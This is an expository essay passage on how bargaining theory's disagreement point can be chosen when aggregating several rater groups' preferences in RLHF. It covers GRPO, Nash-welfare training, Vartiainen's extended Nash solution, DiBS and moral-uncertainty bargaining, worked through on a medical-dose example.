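Disagreement within a group makes the problem worse. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses win rates that measure the share of evaluators who rank one response above another, but not how strongly they prefer it. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in average reward. For instance, if a third of a group's raters put y ten points above y′ and the other two thirds put it 1.1 points below, y wins almost exactly half of its comparisons,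 as it would if everyone were indifferent, even though its average reward is 2.6 points higher.

Collecting better data from raters can narrow this gap. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to do this, including asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one, asking for the best of three responses, and recording how long a rater takes to decide. A developer could also ask raters to choose between one reply for certain and a lottery over two others, which would measure utility over gambles directly. Even then, the utility scale would have an arbitrary zero, so the developer still wouldn't know how far each reply lies above the fallback.

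### Comparing replies with the fallback

The direct remedy is to have raters compare the fallback too. If the fallback is refusal, the comparisons determine r(x, y) − r(x, refusal), the gain that the bargaining rules use, and the unknown constant cancels. Raters don't have to compare refusal with every reply, because the model can add up differences along a chain (F against Q, then Q against refusal). In the example, the disagreement point becomes (0, 6).

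This applies the theory but is not an established training method. The fallback must be something a rater can read beside another response. If the fallback is a policy, such as the current model, the developer has to average the scores of many sampled responses, which is valid only if the scores are utilities. If the fallback is having no model at all, the rater has nothing to read. Somebody must also choose refusal as the fallback before the comparisons can measure its value.

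### Anchors

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour face the same gap. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn a reward function from an expert's demonstrations in one environment and use it in another. Many reward functions explain the demonstrations equally well, so Hao and colleagues select one by choosing an anchor policy μ and a function g, and requiring the average reward of μ in each situation x to equal g(x).

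Several older conventions are special cases. If μ always takes the same action and g is zero, that action has a reward of zero, as in John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines. Economists often use doing nothing, the status quo or an outside option as the anchor. If μ picks every action with equal probability and g is zero, the rewards in each situation sum to zero. In medicine, the anchor can be standard care, with g estimated from records of patient outcomes.

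Hao and colleagues have a single reward function and no bargain, and for them the anchor only picks one description out of many equivalent ones. It does more once a developer normalises several parties' rewards this way and multiplies them. A party's measured gain from policy π is then

average r under π − average r under μ + g(x).

The disagreement point is what each party gets from μ, minus g points. With g at zero, anchoring on refusal gives (0, 6) again. Making the scores of the four replies sum to zero instead puts the disagreement point at their average, (5, 4.75), as though the fallback were a reply drawn at random from the list. The Nash solution is then (6.75, 5.63). This anchor is fragile because adding a second wording of the refusal to the list moves the average to (4, 5) and the Nash solution to (6, 6), even though the model can do nothing new.

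Of these cases, only the medical one bases its zero point on new facts, which come from records of what patients actually got under standard care. In the other cases the zero point is a convention, and we would need a separate argument to show that the parties would end up there without an agreement.

### Subtracting the group mean

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, normalises rewards as a matter of routine. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse what this does. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of responses, observes their rewards and computes for each response an advantage

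A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves every advantage unchanged, so the extra 20 points would not affect GRPO. But GRPO does have a zero, which is the group's mean reward. Vojnovic and Yun show that as the group grows, this mean approaches the average reward of the policy that produced the samples, which is the model as of the latest update. The reference policy is a separate model that enters GRPO only through the penalty for drifting away from it. If the latest model is the example's three-to-one mix of full answers and referrals, the zero is D, at (8, 2). In a group of only two responses, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however much their rewards differ.

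GRPO subtracts the mean to reduce noise when training on one reward, and it involves no bargaining. Using its zero as a disagreement point is again only an application of the theory, and a careless version would fail badly. Measured from D, the harmful response X is 18 points worse for group 1 and 2 points worse for group 2. Both advantages are therefore negative, and since both standard deviations are about 3.46, their product is +3. The product for Q is 0, because Q gives group 1 exactly what it already has. An algorithm that multiplied the groups' advantages would push the model toward X, which both groups like less than the present mixture. Nash's rule excludes such outcomes, and a training objective would have to exclude them explicitly. GRPO's zero also moves with every update.

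### The zero in multi-party RLHF

Zhong and colleagues' method, which they revised in 2026, applies the Nash product to the standard training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. Each party supplies its own comparisons, and the data record whose they are. A party may be one person or a group of stakeholders for whom several raters speak.
2. Each party m gets its own reward, r = θₘ · φ(x, y) + C₀. Here φ is a list of numbers with which a pretrained model represents the prompt and response, θₘ holds the party's weights on those numbers, and C₀ is a constant, the same for everybody. The method assumes that all parties' weights combine a few shared directions, so one party's comparisons also help to estimate the rewards of the others.
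3. Around each party's estimated weights, the method draws a confidence set, which contains all the weights that remain plausible given the data. The set is widest in directions that the comparisons seldom tested.
4. For every policy, the method finds the least favourable plausible weights and computes the geometric mean of the parties' average rewards, which ranks policies as their product does. It then chooses the policy for which this pessimistic figure is highest.

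Zhong and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's Nash welfare is probably close to the best achievable. If the data cover the responses that the best policy would use, the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per party. The confidence sets account for uncertainty about the weights but can't account for C₀, which cancels from every comparison.

The 2024 version used a different zero. For each party and prompt, it subtracted the score of the response that the party liked least, and it mentioned the score under a reference policy as an alternative. In the example, the least-liked replies give (0, 0), the choice is Q, and an extra 20 points for group 2 would have no effect. The 2026 version multiplies the average rewards themselves, including C₀, which must be large enough to keep them all positive. It states that different values of C₀ can favour different policies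 and that its guarantees hold only for the chosen value. Unlike the 2024 zero, this one does not correspond to responses that the model could give.

The second puts each party's disagreement utility C₀ points below its score for an imaginary response whose features are all zero. This makes the zero depend on how the pretrained model happens to encode text. Adding the same list of numbers v to the features of every response leaves all differences between responses, and all predicted choices, unchanged. But it shifts party m's scores by θₘ · v, which generally differs between parties. The same caveat applies to Halpern and colleagues' result that, for linear models, two comparisons per rater can be enough to optimise any welfare function.

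A simulation in the revised paper lets us work out how much C₀ matters. It has 24 parties in three equal clusters, three prompts and nine possible responses, and it uses no language model. Leaving C₀ aside, each cluster has a favourite response worth 3 to 3.5 to its own members and slightly less than zero to everyone else. A compromise response is worth 0.5 to 0.75 to everyone, and another response is worth about −1 to everyone. The method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party separately did. It came much closer than pooling all the comparisons into one reward, which fell far short however much data it had. This is reasonable evidence against pooling the parties' comparisons, though only in a setting built to have distinct clusters.

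Every comparison in the simulation includes the response that all parties dislike, so that response would be an obvious anchor. The objective instead uses C₀ = 8.5, which measures gains from a point about 7.5 below that response. At this value, the best policy gives each cluster its favourite response on one of the three prompts. If C₀ is 40, which the paper's conditions also allow, the best policy gives the first cluster its favourite on all three, and the average rewards of the other two clusters, excluding the constant, fall from 0.75 and 0.58 to −0.42 and −0.58. The 2024 objective would choose the compromise response every time, partly because it multiplies the gains on each prompt before averaging, so a party can't make up for a loss on one prompt with a gain on another.

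The switch at 40 happens because adding a large constant makes everyone's total nearly equal. A one-point gain then raises any party's total by about the same percentage, so the product ranks policies much as the sum does, and the choice again depends on the units. In the example with two groups, adding 100 to both groups' scores leaves the Nash choice at Q, but multiplying group 2's utilities by ten first moves the choice to the referral, as it did for the sum.

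## What can be proved when no disagreement point is given

Since comparisons don't supply the missing point, one option would be a bargaining rule that picks a compromise using only the feasible set, which is everything the model can do. Conley, McLean and Wilkie (1996), in *Reference functions and possibility theorems for cardinal social choice problems*, asked whether the usual axioms allow such a rule. They removed the disagreement point from the axioms behind the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, and reached an impossibility result in each case.

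### Three contradictions

Conley and colleagues work with feasible sets that are convex and comprehensive. In a comprehensive set, if the parties can reach a point, they can also reach every point that gives each of them the same or less.

Deriving the contradiction from Nash's axioms takes three steps. Let x and y be the two parties' utilities, and let A be the set of all points (x, y) with x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 and x + y ≤ 1.

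1. Swapping the parties leaves A unchanged, so symmetry and efficiency require (½, ½).
2. Let B be the part of A in which y is at most ½. It still contains (½, ½), so contraction independence requires the same choice from B.
3. Add ½ to all of party 2's utilities. B turns into the set with x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 and x + y ≤ 1½, which is symmetric, so the choice must be (¾, ¾). Taking the ½ away again gives (¾, ¼) as the choice from B.

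No rule can choose both (½, ½) and (¾, ¼) from the same set. The argument leaves every unit unchanged and moves only party 2's zero, which comparisons between responses do not determine.

With a disagreement point, step 3 fails. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), adding ½ to party 2's utilities moves that point to (0, ½). The feasible set is then symmetric, but the bargaining problem isn't, because party 2 starts half a point ahead. The symmetry axiom therefore doesn't apply.

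The egalitarian axioms also fail on the same two sets. The egalitarian solution needs a common unit, but each party's zero is still arbitrary, so step 3 holds and B gives (¾, ¼). The solution's main axiom is that no party loses when the feasible set grows, but expanding B back to A lowers party 1 from ¾ to ½.

The proof for the Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms uses a different pair of sets. The first has a frontier that runs in straight lines from (1, 0) through (0.8, 0.8) to (0, 1). It is symmetric, so the choice is (0.8, 0.8). In the second, new replies have pushed the frontier out to a single line from (1, 0) to (0.9, 1). Replacing x by 10x − 9 changes only party 1's zero and unit, and it turns this larger set into A, where the choice is (½, ½). In the old units that is (0.95, 0.5), so party 2's result has dropped from 0.8 to 0.5. Individual monotonicity forbids this drop, because party 1's best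 possible result is still 1 and party 2 can now get at least as much as before at every level of x.

A rule that uses only the feasible set must therefore lack some desirable property. Adding utilities violates scale invariance. Peitler and Schlag's normalised sum is scale invariant but violates contraction independence, since removing a reply can change the range used to normalise utilities. The difficulty is an old one in the theory of voting and social choice. As Mariotti recalls in *Fair Bargains*, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when people report how strongly they prefer things, unless their utilities can also be compared in some way.

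### Reference functions

Conley and colleagues address this with a reference function, which assigns each feasible set a point from which to measure gains. They restrict the invariance and comparison axioms to pairs of feasible sets that have the same reference point. Each of the three sets of axioms then has a solution again, close to its solution in ordinary bargaining.

One possible reference function gives each party what it would get if the other had its best result. In A, each party gets 0 when the other gets its maximum, so the reference point is (0, 0). In B, party 1 still gets ½ when party 2 gets its maximum, so the reference point is (½, 0). Because the reference points differ, contraction independence no longer links the two sets. Maximising the product of gains over the reference point gives (½, ½) in A and (¾, ¼) in B, the two answers that conflicted before.

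A reference function is a formula that computes a disagreement point from the outcomes the model can produce. One of many such formulas uses the worst point, which is (0, 0) for the four replies, and the Nash solution is then the qualified answer Q, at (8, 5). Another uses the point halfway between each group's worst and best results, (5, 4), and the Nash solution is then (7.5, 5.25). If the zero or unit of a group's utility scale changes, both disagreement points change to match, so scale invariance gives no reason to prefer either formula.

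The main objection to the approach, which Vartiainen raises in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (2007), is that each set of axioms is compatible with a whole family of solutions, one for each reference function. The axioms therefore replace an unexplained point with an unexplained formula. This is still some progress, because the same formula has to apply to every prompt and people can argue about it before they know whom it favours.

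In *Extending the Nash Solution to Choice Problems with Reference Points*, Sudhölter and Zarzuelo (2012) show that little else is needed once a reference point is given. They characterise a generalised Nash solution for any number of parties. The feasible set has to be smooth but not convex, and the reference point doesn't have to be feasible. It can be a list of demands that no policy meets in full, in which case the solution divides the shortfalls instead of the gains. Their axioms differ from Nash's and include a condition on how solutions behave when two problems are added together. The theorem doesn't help to find a reference point.

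### Choosing both points at once

Vartiainen stops treating the reference point as an input. He starts with the example of two roommates in the only free apartment in town, who have to agree on cleaning, music and guests. If they fail to agree, they will still live together and behave in some way, but nobody can predict how. A developer who will train some model regardless of what the raters want is in much the same position.

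His rule picks a pair of feasible points, a compromise s and a reference point r, that maximises

(s₁ − r₁) × (s₂ − r₂),

with r no better than s for either party. He calls it the extended Nash solution. Given r, the point s is the ordinary Nash solution. Given s, the point r is what Nash's rule would pick if both scales were turned upside down, so that the parties were bargaining over losses.

Vartiainen proves that the extended Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies four of Nash's axioms, adapted to pairs made up of a compromise and a disagreement point. First, the compromise must be efficient. Second, if the zero or unit of one party's utility scale changes, both points must change in the same way. Third, if the feasible set is symmetric, the rule must select at least one pair in which both points give the parties equal utilities. Fourth, if the feasible set shrinks but still contains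 both points of a selected pair, that pair must remain selected and no new pairs may be selected.

The proof applies Nash's geometric argument to both sides of the feasible set. On the four replies, the rule selects s = (8, 5) and r of about (4.83, 3.10). Changing the zero and unit of each group's utility turns s into (1, 1) and r into (−1, −1). The two utilities then add up to 2 for Q, 1.37 for C, −2 for F and −2 for R, so the feasible set lies between the lines where the sum is 2 and −2. The proof then encloses the set in a large symmetric shape, here a rectangle with sides on both lines. If everything in the rectangle were feasible, symmetry would put both points on the diagonal and efficiency would put s at (1, 1). An argument like the one that ruled out half of Q in ordinary bargaining shows that r can't lie partway between s and something worse, so r must be (−1, −1). Cutting the rectangle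 back to the feasible set removes neither point, so the rule must still select them.

That shows that the rule selects every maximising pair. To show that it selects no others, Vartiainen supposes that it also selects a pair with a smaller product. He shrinks the feasible set until that pair is the only selected pair left, but keeps two points very close to a maximising pair. By the extended contraction axiom, the rule must now select only the inferior pair. But by the first half of the proof, it must select whichever pair has the largest product in the smaller set, which is a different pair, so the supposition is false.

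The earlier contradiction disappears because shrinking the feasible set can remove the reference point as well as options. Vartiainen's feasible sets are bounded, so suppose that A gives each party at least −½, and that B gives party 1 at least 0 and party 2 at least −½. B is still part of A and still becomes symmetric after the shift, so the ordinary axioms still conflict. The extended Nash solution picks (½, ½) from A, with (−½, −½) as the reference point. B contains (½, ½) but not (−½, −½), so the extended axiom doesn't require the same choice from B. The solution instead picks (¾, ¼) from B, with (0, −½) as the reference point.

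### Two extended Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

Vartiainen also defines an extended Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but only to show that his theorem needs the contraction axiom. This solution uses the line from the worst point, which lists each party's lowest utility anywhere in the feasible set, to the utopia point, which lists each party's highest. The compromise is the best feasible point on the line, and the reference point is the worst feasible one. For the four replies, the line runs from (0, 0) to (10, 8). It enters the feasible set at the reference point, (4.29, 3.43), and leaves at the compromise, (6.92, 5.54). The ordinary solution with (0, 0) as the disagreement point gives the same compromise.

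Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2011), in *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement*, give the same name to a different rule, which they developed as a solution in its own right. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, describes it as using the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution twice. The compromise is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution measured from the reference point, and the reference point is the upside-down Kalai-Smorodinsky solution measured from the compromise. Each point therefore limits which outcomes count in finding the other, whereas Vartiainen's line depends only on the extremes of the whole set.

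In the example, the double construction doesn't count the full answer F toward group 1's greatest possible gain, because F leaves group 2 below the reference point. Refusal still counts among the poor outcomes. The rule gives a compromise of (5.87, 6.06) and a reference point of (2.91, 4.25), which is about one point worse for group 1 than Vartiainen's version.

Bozbay and colleagues identify a large domain on which their rule selects a single pair, and they give two sets of axioms that characterise it on parts of that domain. According to Thomson, applying the same double construction to the egalitarian solution would often produce inefficient compromises, and a lexicographic version that fixed this would select a continuum of pairs.

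### What happens to the four replies

The table compares the three rules on the original list of replies and on the same list with the addition of X, the harmful response worth (−10, 0). When X is included, all three rules use it as the reference point.

| Rule | Reference point, four replies | Compromise, four replies | Compromise with X added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Nash | (4.83, 3.10) | (8, 5) | (4, 7) |
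| Extended Kalai-Smorodinsky, Vartiainen | (4.29, 3.43) | (6.92, 5.54) | (5.56, 6.22) |
| Extended Kalai-Smorodinsky, Bozbay and colleagues | (2.91, 4.25) | (5.87, 6.06) | (5.56, 6.22) |

Whenever a single feasible outcome is the worst one for everybody, all three rules take it as the reference point and reduce to ordinary bargaining from that point. If X is replaced by the error message, worth (0, 0), the extended Nash solution returns to Q and both Kalai-Smorodinsky versions give (6.92, 5.54). Choosing which outcomes to list then also chooses the disagreement point. Under the extended Nash solution, listing X halves group 1's utility, although nobody wants the model to produce X. This happens because X is far worse for group 1 than anything else on the list, so any decent compromise now looks like a large gain for that group. A language model can produce endless gibberish and abuse, so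 leaving such replies off the list has to be justified.

Small errors in measuring utilities can matter as much as the list of replies. Vartiainen notes that the extended Nash solution isn't continuous, so a slight change in the feasible set can make the choice jump. In the four-reply example, group 2 values refusal at 6. If it valued refusal at 5.1, the compromise would still be Q. At 4.9, the compromise would be (4.1, 6.95), with refusal itself as the reference point. At exactly 5, every compromise between (4, 7) and (8, 5) ties for the largest product. So a difference of 0.2 in group 2's value for refusal, which neither compromise uses, can lower group 1's utility by almost four points. Ties can occur only where the feasible set has flat sides. Strict convexity would rule those out, but mixing a finite list of replies produces them. Vartiainen's Kalai-Smorodinsky compromise doesn't move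 in this case, because group 2's value for refusal stays between its lowest utility, 0, and its highest, 8.

### Would anyone accept the reference point as a fallback?

When a user asks about exceeding a labelled dose, the extended Nash reference point for the four replies corresponds to a model that chooses at random, answering in full about 48% of the time and refusing the other 52%.

It is hard to see who would put such a policy into effect if the groups failed to agree, since both prefer Q to it and the developer has Q available. Group 2 also prefers refusal, which it values at 6, to both the reference point and the compromise. If refusal is the actual outcome without an agreement, the extended Nash solution leaves group 2 one point below its disagreement utility, even though group 2 prefers that solution to the reference point.

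Vartiainen criticises writers on arbitration for rarely explaining why failed talks would lead to their disagreement point. In his own account, s is an acceptable compromise given that the parties would end up at r without cooperation. The outcome r is at least possible for the roommates, since any stable pattern of behaviour might emerge between them, including a bad one. It is also possible for a language model, but a developer chooses the model deliberately and has no reason to choose one that everybody dislikes. The axioms show that r fits together with s, but they give no evidence that r would happen.

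On a weaker reading, which Vartiainen also offers, negotiation narrows the options until only two are left, one of which everybody prefers. Then r is just the last option to be rejected, and nobody has to carry it out. Bozbay and colleagues moved toward this reading. The working-paper version of *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement* interprets the second outcome as what results if the parties reject the compromise, while the published version says only that it may serve as a reference point and gives other interpretations too. The weaker reading is easier to defend, but it gives up individual rationality in any useful sense, because a party that gets more than an arbitrary reference point may still get no more than it could have had by refusing to agree.

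These rules all come from published work in bargaining theory, and using them to train a language model would be an application of that theory. The jump at 5 would be a concern for anyone who has to estimate utilities from noisy labels.

### Two parties, and more than two replies

Vartiainen's uniqueness theorem covers two parties. The product of gains is no harder to compute with more parties, but his proof doesn't show that the axioms still single it out. His Kalai-Smorodinsky construction can fail with three parties. In the earlier example, where the fallback is worth 0 to everyone and the two replies are worth (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the line from the worst point to the utopia point touches the feasible set only at (0, 0, 0), so the rule would select the fallback as the compromise.

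The rules also need at least one feasible outcome that is worse for both parties than another. Suppose the model can only answer in full or refuse. The feasible set is then the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 6), where one group always loses when the other gains. No r lies below any s, so the product of gains is never positive, and Vartiainen excludes such sets from his theorem. Yet a choice between two replies that the groups rank in opposite order is the simplest conflict a developer could face. A bargaining rule could settle it by using a disagreement point outside this set, such as the error message at (0, 0). With that point, both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give an even mix of the two replies.

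### Bargaining without utilities

A newer proposal seems to avoid the problem by not using utilities. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) consider a mediator who knows only which way each party would like to move from the current proposal. They do this partly because reward-model scores can be distorted in ways that scale invariance doesn't cover.

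In the simplest example from Gupta and colleagues, two parties must agree on a number x between 0 and 1. Party 1 wants x to be 0 and has a cost of x², while party 2 wants it to be 1 and has a cost of (x − 1)². Each has a cost of 1 if they fail to agree. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both ½. If party 1's cost is changed to x⁴, the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62, although party 1 still ranks all the options the same way and each party still wants to move in the same direction from every point. A mediator who sees only these directions can't tell the two cases apart, and Gupta and colleagues prove that no method based on directions alone can find either solution in general.

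They propose a different one, the Direction-based Bargaining Solution, or DiBS. The mediator first finds each party's favourite option and then repeatedly updates the proposal:

new x = old x + step size × the sum over parties of (distance to the party's favourite × the party's preferred direction).

A party pulls harder the further the proposal is from what it wants. In the example, party 1 pulls toward 0 with strength x and party 2 pulls toward 1 with strength 1 − x, so the proposal settles at ½ whichever cost function party 1 has. The strength must depend on distance, because if both parties always pulled equally hard, the proposal would stay wherever it started, and the starting point would become a status quo that nobody had agreed to.

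Gupta and colleagues prove that if the costs are smooth and strongly convex, DiBS converges to efficient points. They tested it on ten simulated agents that had to agree on a formation. Distorting the costs of half the agents shifted the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes heavily toward those agents, while the DiBS outcome stayed balanced. In 100 simulated investment problems, the mediator could use yes-or-no comparisons instead of exact directions, and the error shrank as it asked more questions. Neither test involved a language model, and they leave large-scale learning to future work.

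The definition of the bargaining game still includes a disagreement cost for each party, as the reason to take part, but the DiBS update never uses it. DiBS can therefore calculate a compromise without a disagreement point, but that compromise may not be acceptable to both parties. Suppose party 1's cost function is again x², and a better fallback lowers its disagreement cost from 1 to 0.2. Options below about 0.45 are still better than disagreement for both parties, and the Nash solution moves to about 0.25. DiBS stays at ½, where party 1's cost is 0.25, so party 1 would do better to walk away at a cost of 0.2.

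The example reflects a more general limit. Thomson notes a theorem that, with two parties, no rule can both be unaffected by every order-preserving distortion of utility and guarantee that both parties gain over the disagreement point. The theorem covers rules that use only utilities, so it doesn't apply directly to DiBS, which also uses the options themselves. But DiBS is protected against distorted utilities because it ignores how good the fallback is, so it can't guarantee that both parties gain over the fallback either.

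DiBS also introduces a new arbitrary scale, the measure of distance between policies. Imagine a model with a caution setting from 0, which group 1 likes best, to 1, which group 2 likes best. DiBS chooses 0.5. If an engineer renumbers the dial so that each new setting is the square of the old one, DiBS again chooses 0.5, but that is now the old setting of 0.71. The renumbering changes neither the groups' preferences nor the model's behaviour at any position of the dial. With a real model, the developer would have to choose how to measure distance between whole policies, such as by response probabilities or network weights. Raters' preferences don't determine that choice, just as they don't determine the zero point of their utilities.

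## Disagreement points computed from the available options

A reference function computes a disagreement point from the list of options, but the theorems leave open which function to use. Some of the most explicit candidates come from work on moral uncertainty, which studies how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat the theories as parties to a bargain and use the Nash solution, weighting each theory by the probability the person assigns to it. The bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if two theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the disagreement point as a free choice, to be judged by whether it leads to sensible advice. A developer who bargains on behalf of groups of raters can test the candidates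 in the same way.

### Two worst points and a lottery

The simplest candidate is the worst point over all options, which is (0, 0) for the four replies. The 2024 version of Zhong and colleagues' training objective measures gains from this point on each prompt.

Another candidate is the worst point over the Pareto frontier alone, which combines each group's lowest payoff there. Group 1 does worst at the referral C, where it gets 2, and group 2 does worst at the full answer F, where it gets 0, so the worst point is (2, 0). Refusal no longer affects it, because refusal isn't on the frontier.

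The random-dictator point comes from a lottery in which each party's chance of winning equals its weight and the winner chooses alone. With equal weights, the model gives the full answer half the time and the referral otherwise, which is worth (6, 4). This point and the frontier's worst point come from the philosophical work, and using them to train a language model would be an application of that work.

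The Nash solution is the qualified answer Q, at (8, 5), with all three disagreement points. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution varies a little. It is (6.92, 5.54) with the worst point over all replies, (7.33, 5.33) with the frontier's worst point and (7.5, 5.25) with the random-dictator point.

The three formulas agree completely if the model can only answer in full or refer the user elsewhere. Both worst points are then (2, 0). If the model gives the full answer with probability p, the groups gain 8p and 8(1 − p), and the weighted product

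(8p)^θ × (8(1 − p))^(1−θ)

is largest at p = θ. Each group gets its favourite reply as often as its weight would win it the lottery, so the Nash solution is the random-dictator point. Starting from that point changes nothing, since neither group can gain without a loss to the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this for any two options that two parties rank in opposite order.

When a good compromise is available, however, moderate changes in the weights can have no effect on the Nash solution. In another of their examples, three options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and gains are measured from (0, 0). The Nash solution is then the middle option for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

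### Adding a reply that nobody wants

An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it compelling that adding a dominated option shouldn't change the choice. This condition is weaker than contraction independence, which also covers undominated options that aren't chosen.

In their example, Abdullah awards philanthropic grants and is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient creatures do. The table shows how good each of four applications is under each view.

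| Application | All sentient creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat study, and it seems clear that Abdullah should choose among the other three applications as if he had never received it. But suppose he gives the two views equal weight and measures each view's gains from its lowest score across all the applications. Without the rat study, the disagreement point is (10, 0), and eradicating the disease has the largest product of gains, 5 × 9 = 45. With the rat study, the point drops to (−50, 0). The product for disease eradication is now 65 × 9 = 585, while the product for cash transfers is 60 × 10 = 600, so the money goes to cash transfers. Adding a proposal to torment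 rats therefore leads to an outcome that is five points worse on the view that cares about them.

Adding the harmful response X, worth (−10, 0), to the four replies has the same effect. It lowers the worst point to (−10, 0), which moves the Nash solution to (4, 7) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to (5.56, 6.22). The extended rules give the same solutions when X is their reference point.

Using the worst possible world as the disagreement point can distort the bargain without limit. Suppose policies A and B are scored under two moral views, the first covering suffering everywhere and the second covering only one neighbourhood. Measured from the status quo, A is worth (2, 10) and B is worth (4, 6), so B is chosen because it has the larger product, 24 against 20. The worst possible world is 10,000 points below the status quo under the first view and 2 points below it under the second. Measured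 from there, A has a product of 10,002 × 12, about 120,000, and B has a product of 10,004 × 8, about 80,000. The choice switches to A, which is worth less than B under the first view.

A party with almost no weight can even get everything it wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this happens with two options, as part of a discussion of fanaticism, the tendency of very improbable theories to dictate decisions because they claim enormous stakes. In the case of F and C, the Nash solution is the referral every time if

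(1 − θ) / θ > (8 / (2 − d₁)) × ((8 − d₂) / 8).

Adding a response worth (−1000, 0) and using the worst point as the disagreement point makes the right-hand side about 0.008, so group 2 gets the referral every time with as little as 1% of the weight. With that weight, it would get the referral 1% of the time if the disagreement point were the frontier's worst point or the random-dictator point.

The frontier's worst point and the random-dictator point pass the dominated-option test because a dominated option is never on the frontier and never anybody's sole favourite. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer the frontier's worst point to the worst point over everything for this reason. It is a good reason, but an option that is only just undominated can still move both points. Suppose the model gains a fifth reply, E, which refers the user elsewhere and also reports them to the platform's moderators.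 Group 1 values E at −10, the same as X. Group 2 values it at 8.2, slightly more than the 8 it gives the plain referral. E is now on the frontier and is group 2's favourite, so the frontier's worst point falls to (−10, 0) and the random-dictator point to (0, 4.1).

| Formula | Point for the four replies | Nash solution | Nash with X added | Nash with E added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst point, all replies | (0, 0) | (8, 5) | (4, 7) | (4, 7) |
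| Worst point, frontier only | (2, 0) | (8, 5) | (8, 5) | (4, 7) |
| Random dictator | (6, 4) | (8, 5) | (8, 5) | (4.9, 6.55) |

None of the solutions in the last column uses E. Group 2's preference for E over C is so weak that noisy labels could easily reverse it. C would then dominate E, and the last column would return to (8, 5) in the lower two rows. If group 2 were exactly indifferent, the random-dictator point wouldn't be well defined, because the lottery could give group 1 anything from 0 to 6 depending on how group 2 broke the tie. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention this gap in the definition but don't resolve it. A natural fix is to have the winner break ties in the other party's favour, but that wouldn't help with a preference of 0.2, because it isn't a tie.

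### An imagined worst state

Fixing the disagreement point outside the list also protects it from changes to the list. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura did this in 1979, when they gave axioms for the Nash social welfare function. They assumed a state that is among the worst imaginable for every individual, such as everybody's death, and ranked outcomes by the product of people's gains over it. Using this to train a model would again be an application of the theory.

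Neither X nor E would move such a point, but the Nash product would then depend on how the groups compare the disputed replies with the catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe is worth −1000 to group 1 and −300 to group 2. At Q the gains are 1008 and 305, so one point for group 2 counts as much as 3.3 points for group 1. Q can be the Nash solution only if this exchange rate is between 0.4 and 2, so the solution is the referral instead. If the two catastrophe values are swapped, the solution is the full answer. In both cases, the group that dreads the catastrophe less, relative to its stake in medical questions, gets its favourite reply.

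Someone who thinks that death is about equally bad for most people might defend this outcome. When the disagreement point is this distant, the product ranks ordinary replies almost exactly as a sum of utilities would if they were scaled to make the catastrophe equally bad for everyone. They might accept that scale as a common unit and conclude that group 2 cares more about the medical question. But this compares utilities between people, which scale invariance was meant to make unnecessary. It also requires a developer to find out how raters would trade a better reply to a question about medicines against a tiny risk of universal death, and their answers would probably be worthless.

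### Letting each party control its own share

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) models the disagreement point on a marketplace, where people can keep what they own if they don't want to trade. In its example, Jane wants to give away her fortune and is unsure between a moral theory that favors paying for deworming pills for distant children and one that favors supporting local soup kitchens. Each theory owns a share of the money equal to the probability Jane gives it, and without a deal, each share is spent as that theory recommends. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) and Lloyd's *The Property Rights Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2022) developed earlier versions of the idea.

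In Jane's case, no other use of the money is better than the split on both theories, so she divides it in proportion to their shares. In a second case, Jane finds two other theories equally plausible. On one, it is good for more happy people to exist, while on the other, creating people is gravely wrong. If she gave half of her money to fertility treatment and half to contraception, the effects would cancel out, and the result would be worth 0 on both theories. Spending everything on bed nets against malaria would be worth 3 on both, and this is the Nash solution.

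Many choices can't be divided like money. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues treat the theories as bargainers. Each gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the theory's probability, and they can make contracts before the draw. Suppose a flood threatens 10 giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries trapped in another. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves some of each. One theory values all the animals equally, and the other values a canary a quarter as much as a giraffe.

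| Action | Animals count equally | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |

If the theories are equally probable, the lottery is worth (15, 7.5). Both theories prefer blocking neither shaft to the lottery, and blocking neither is the Nash solution.

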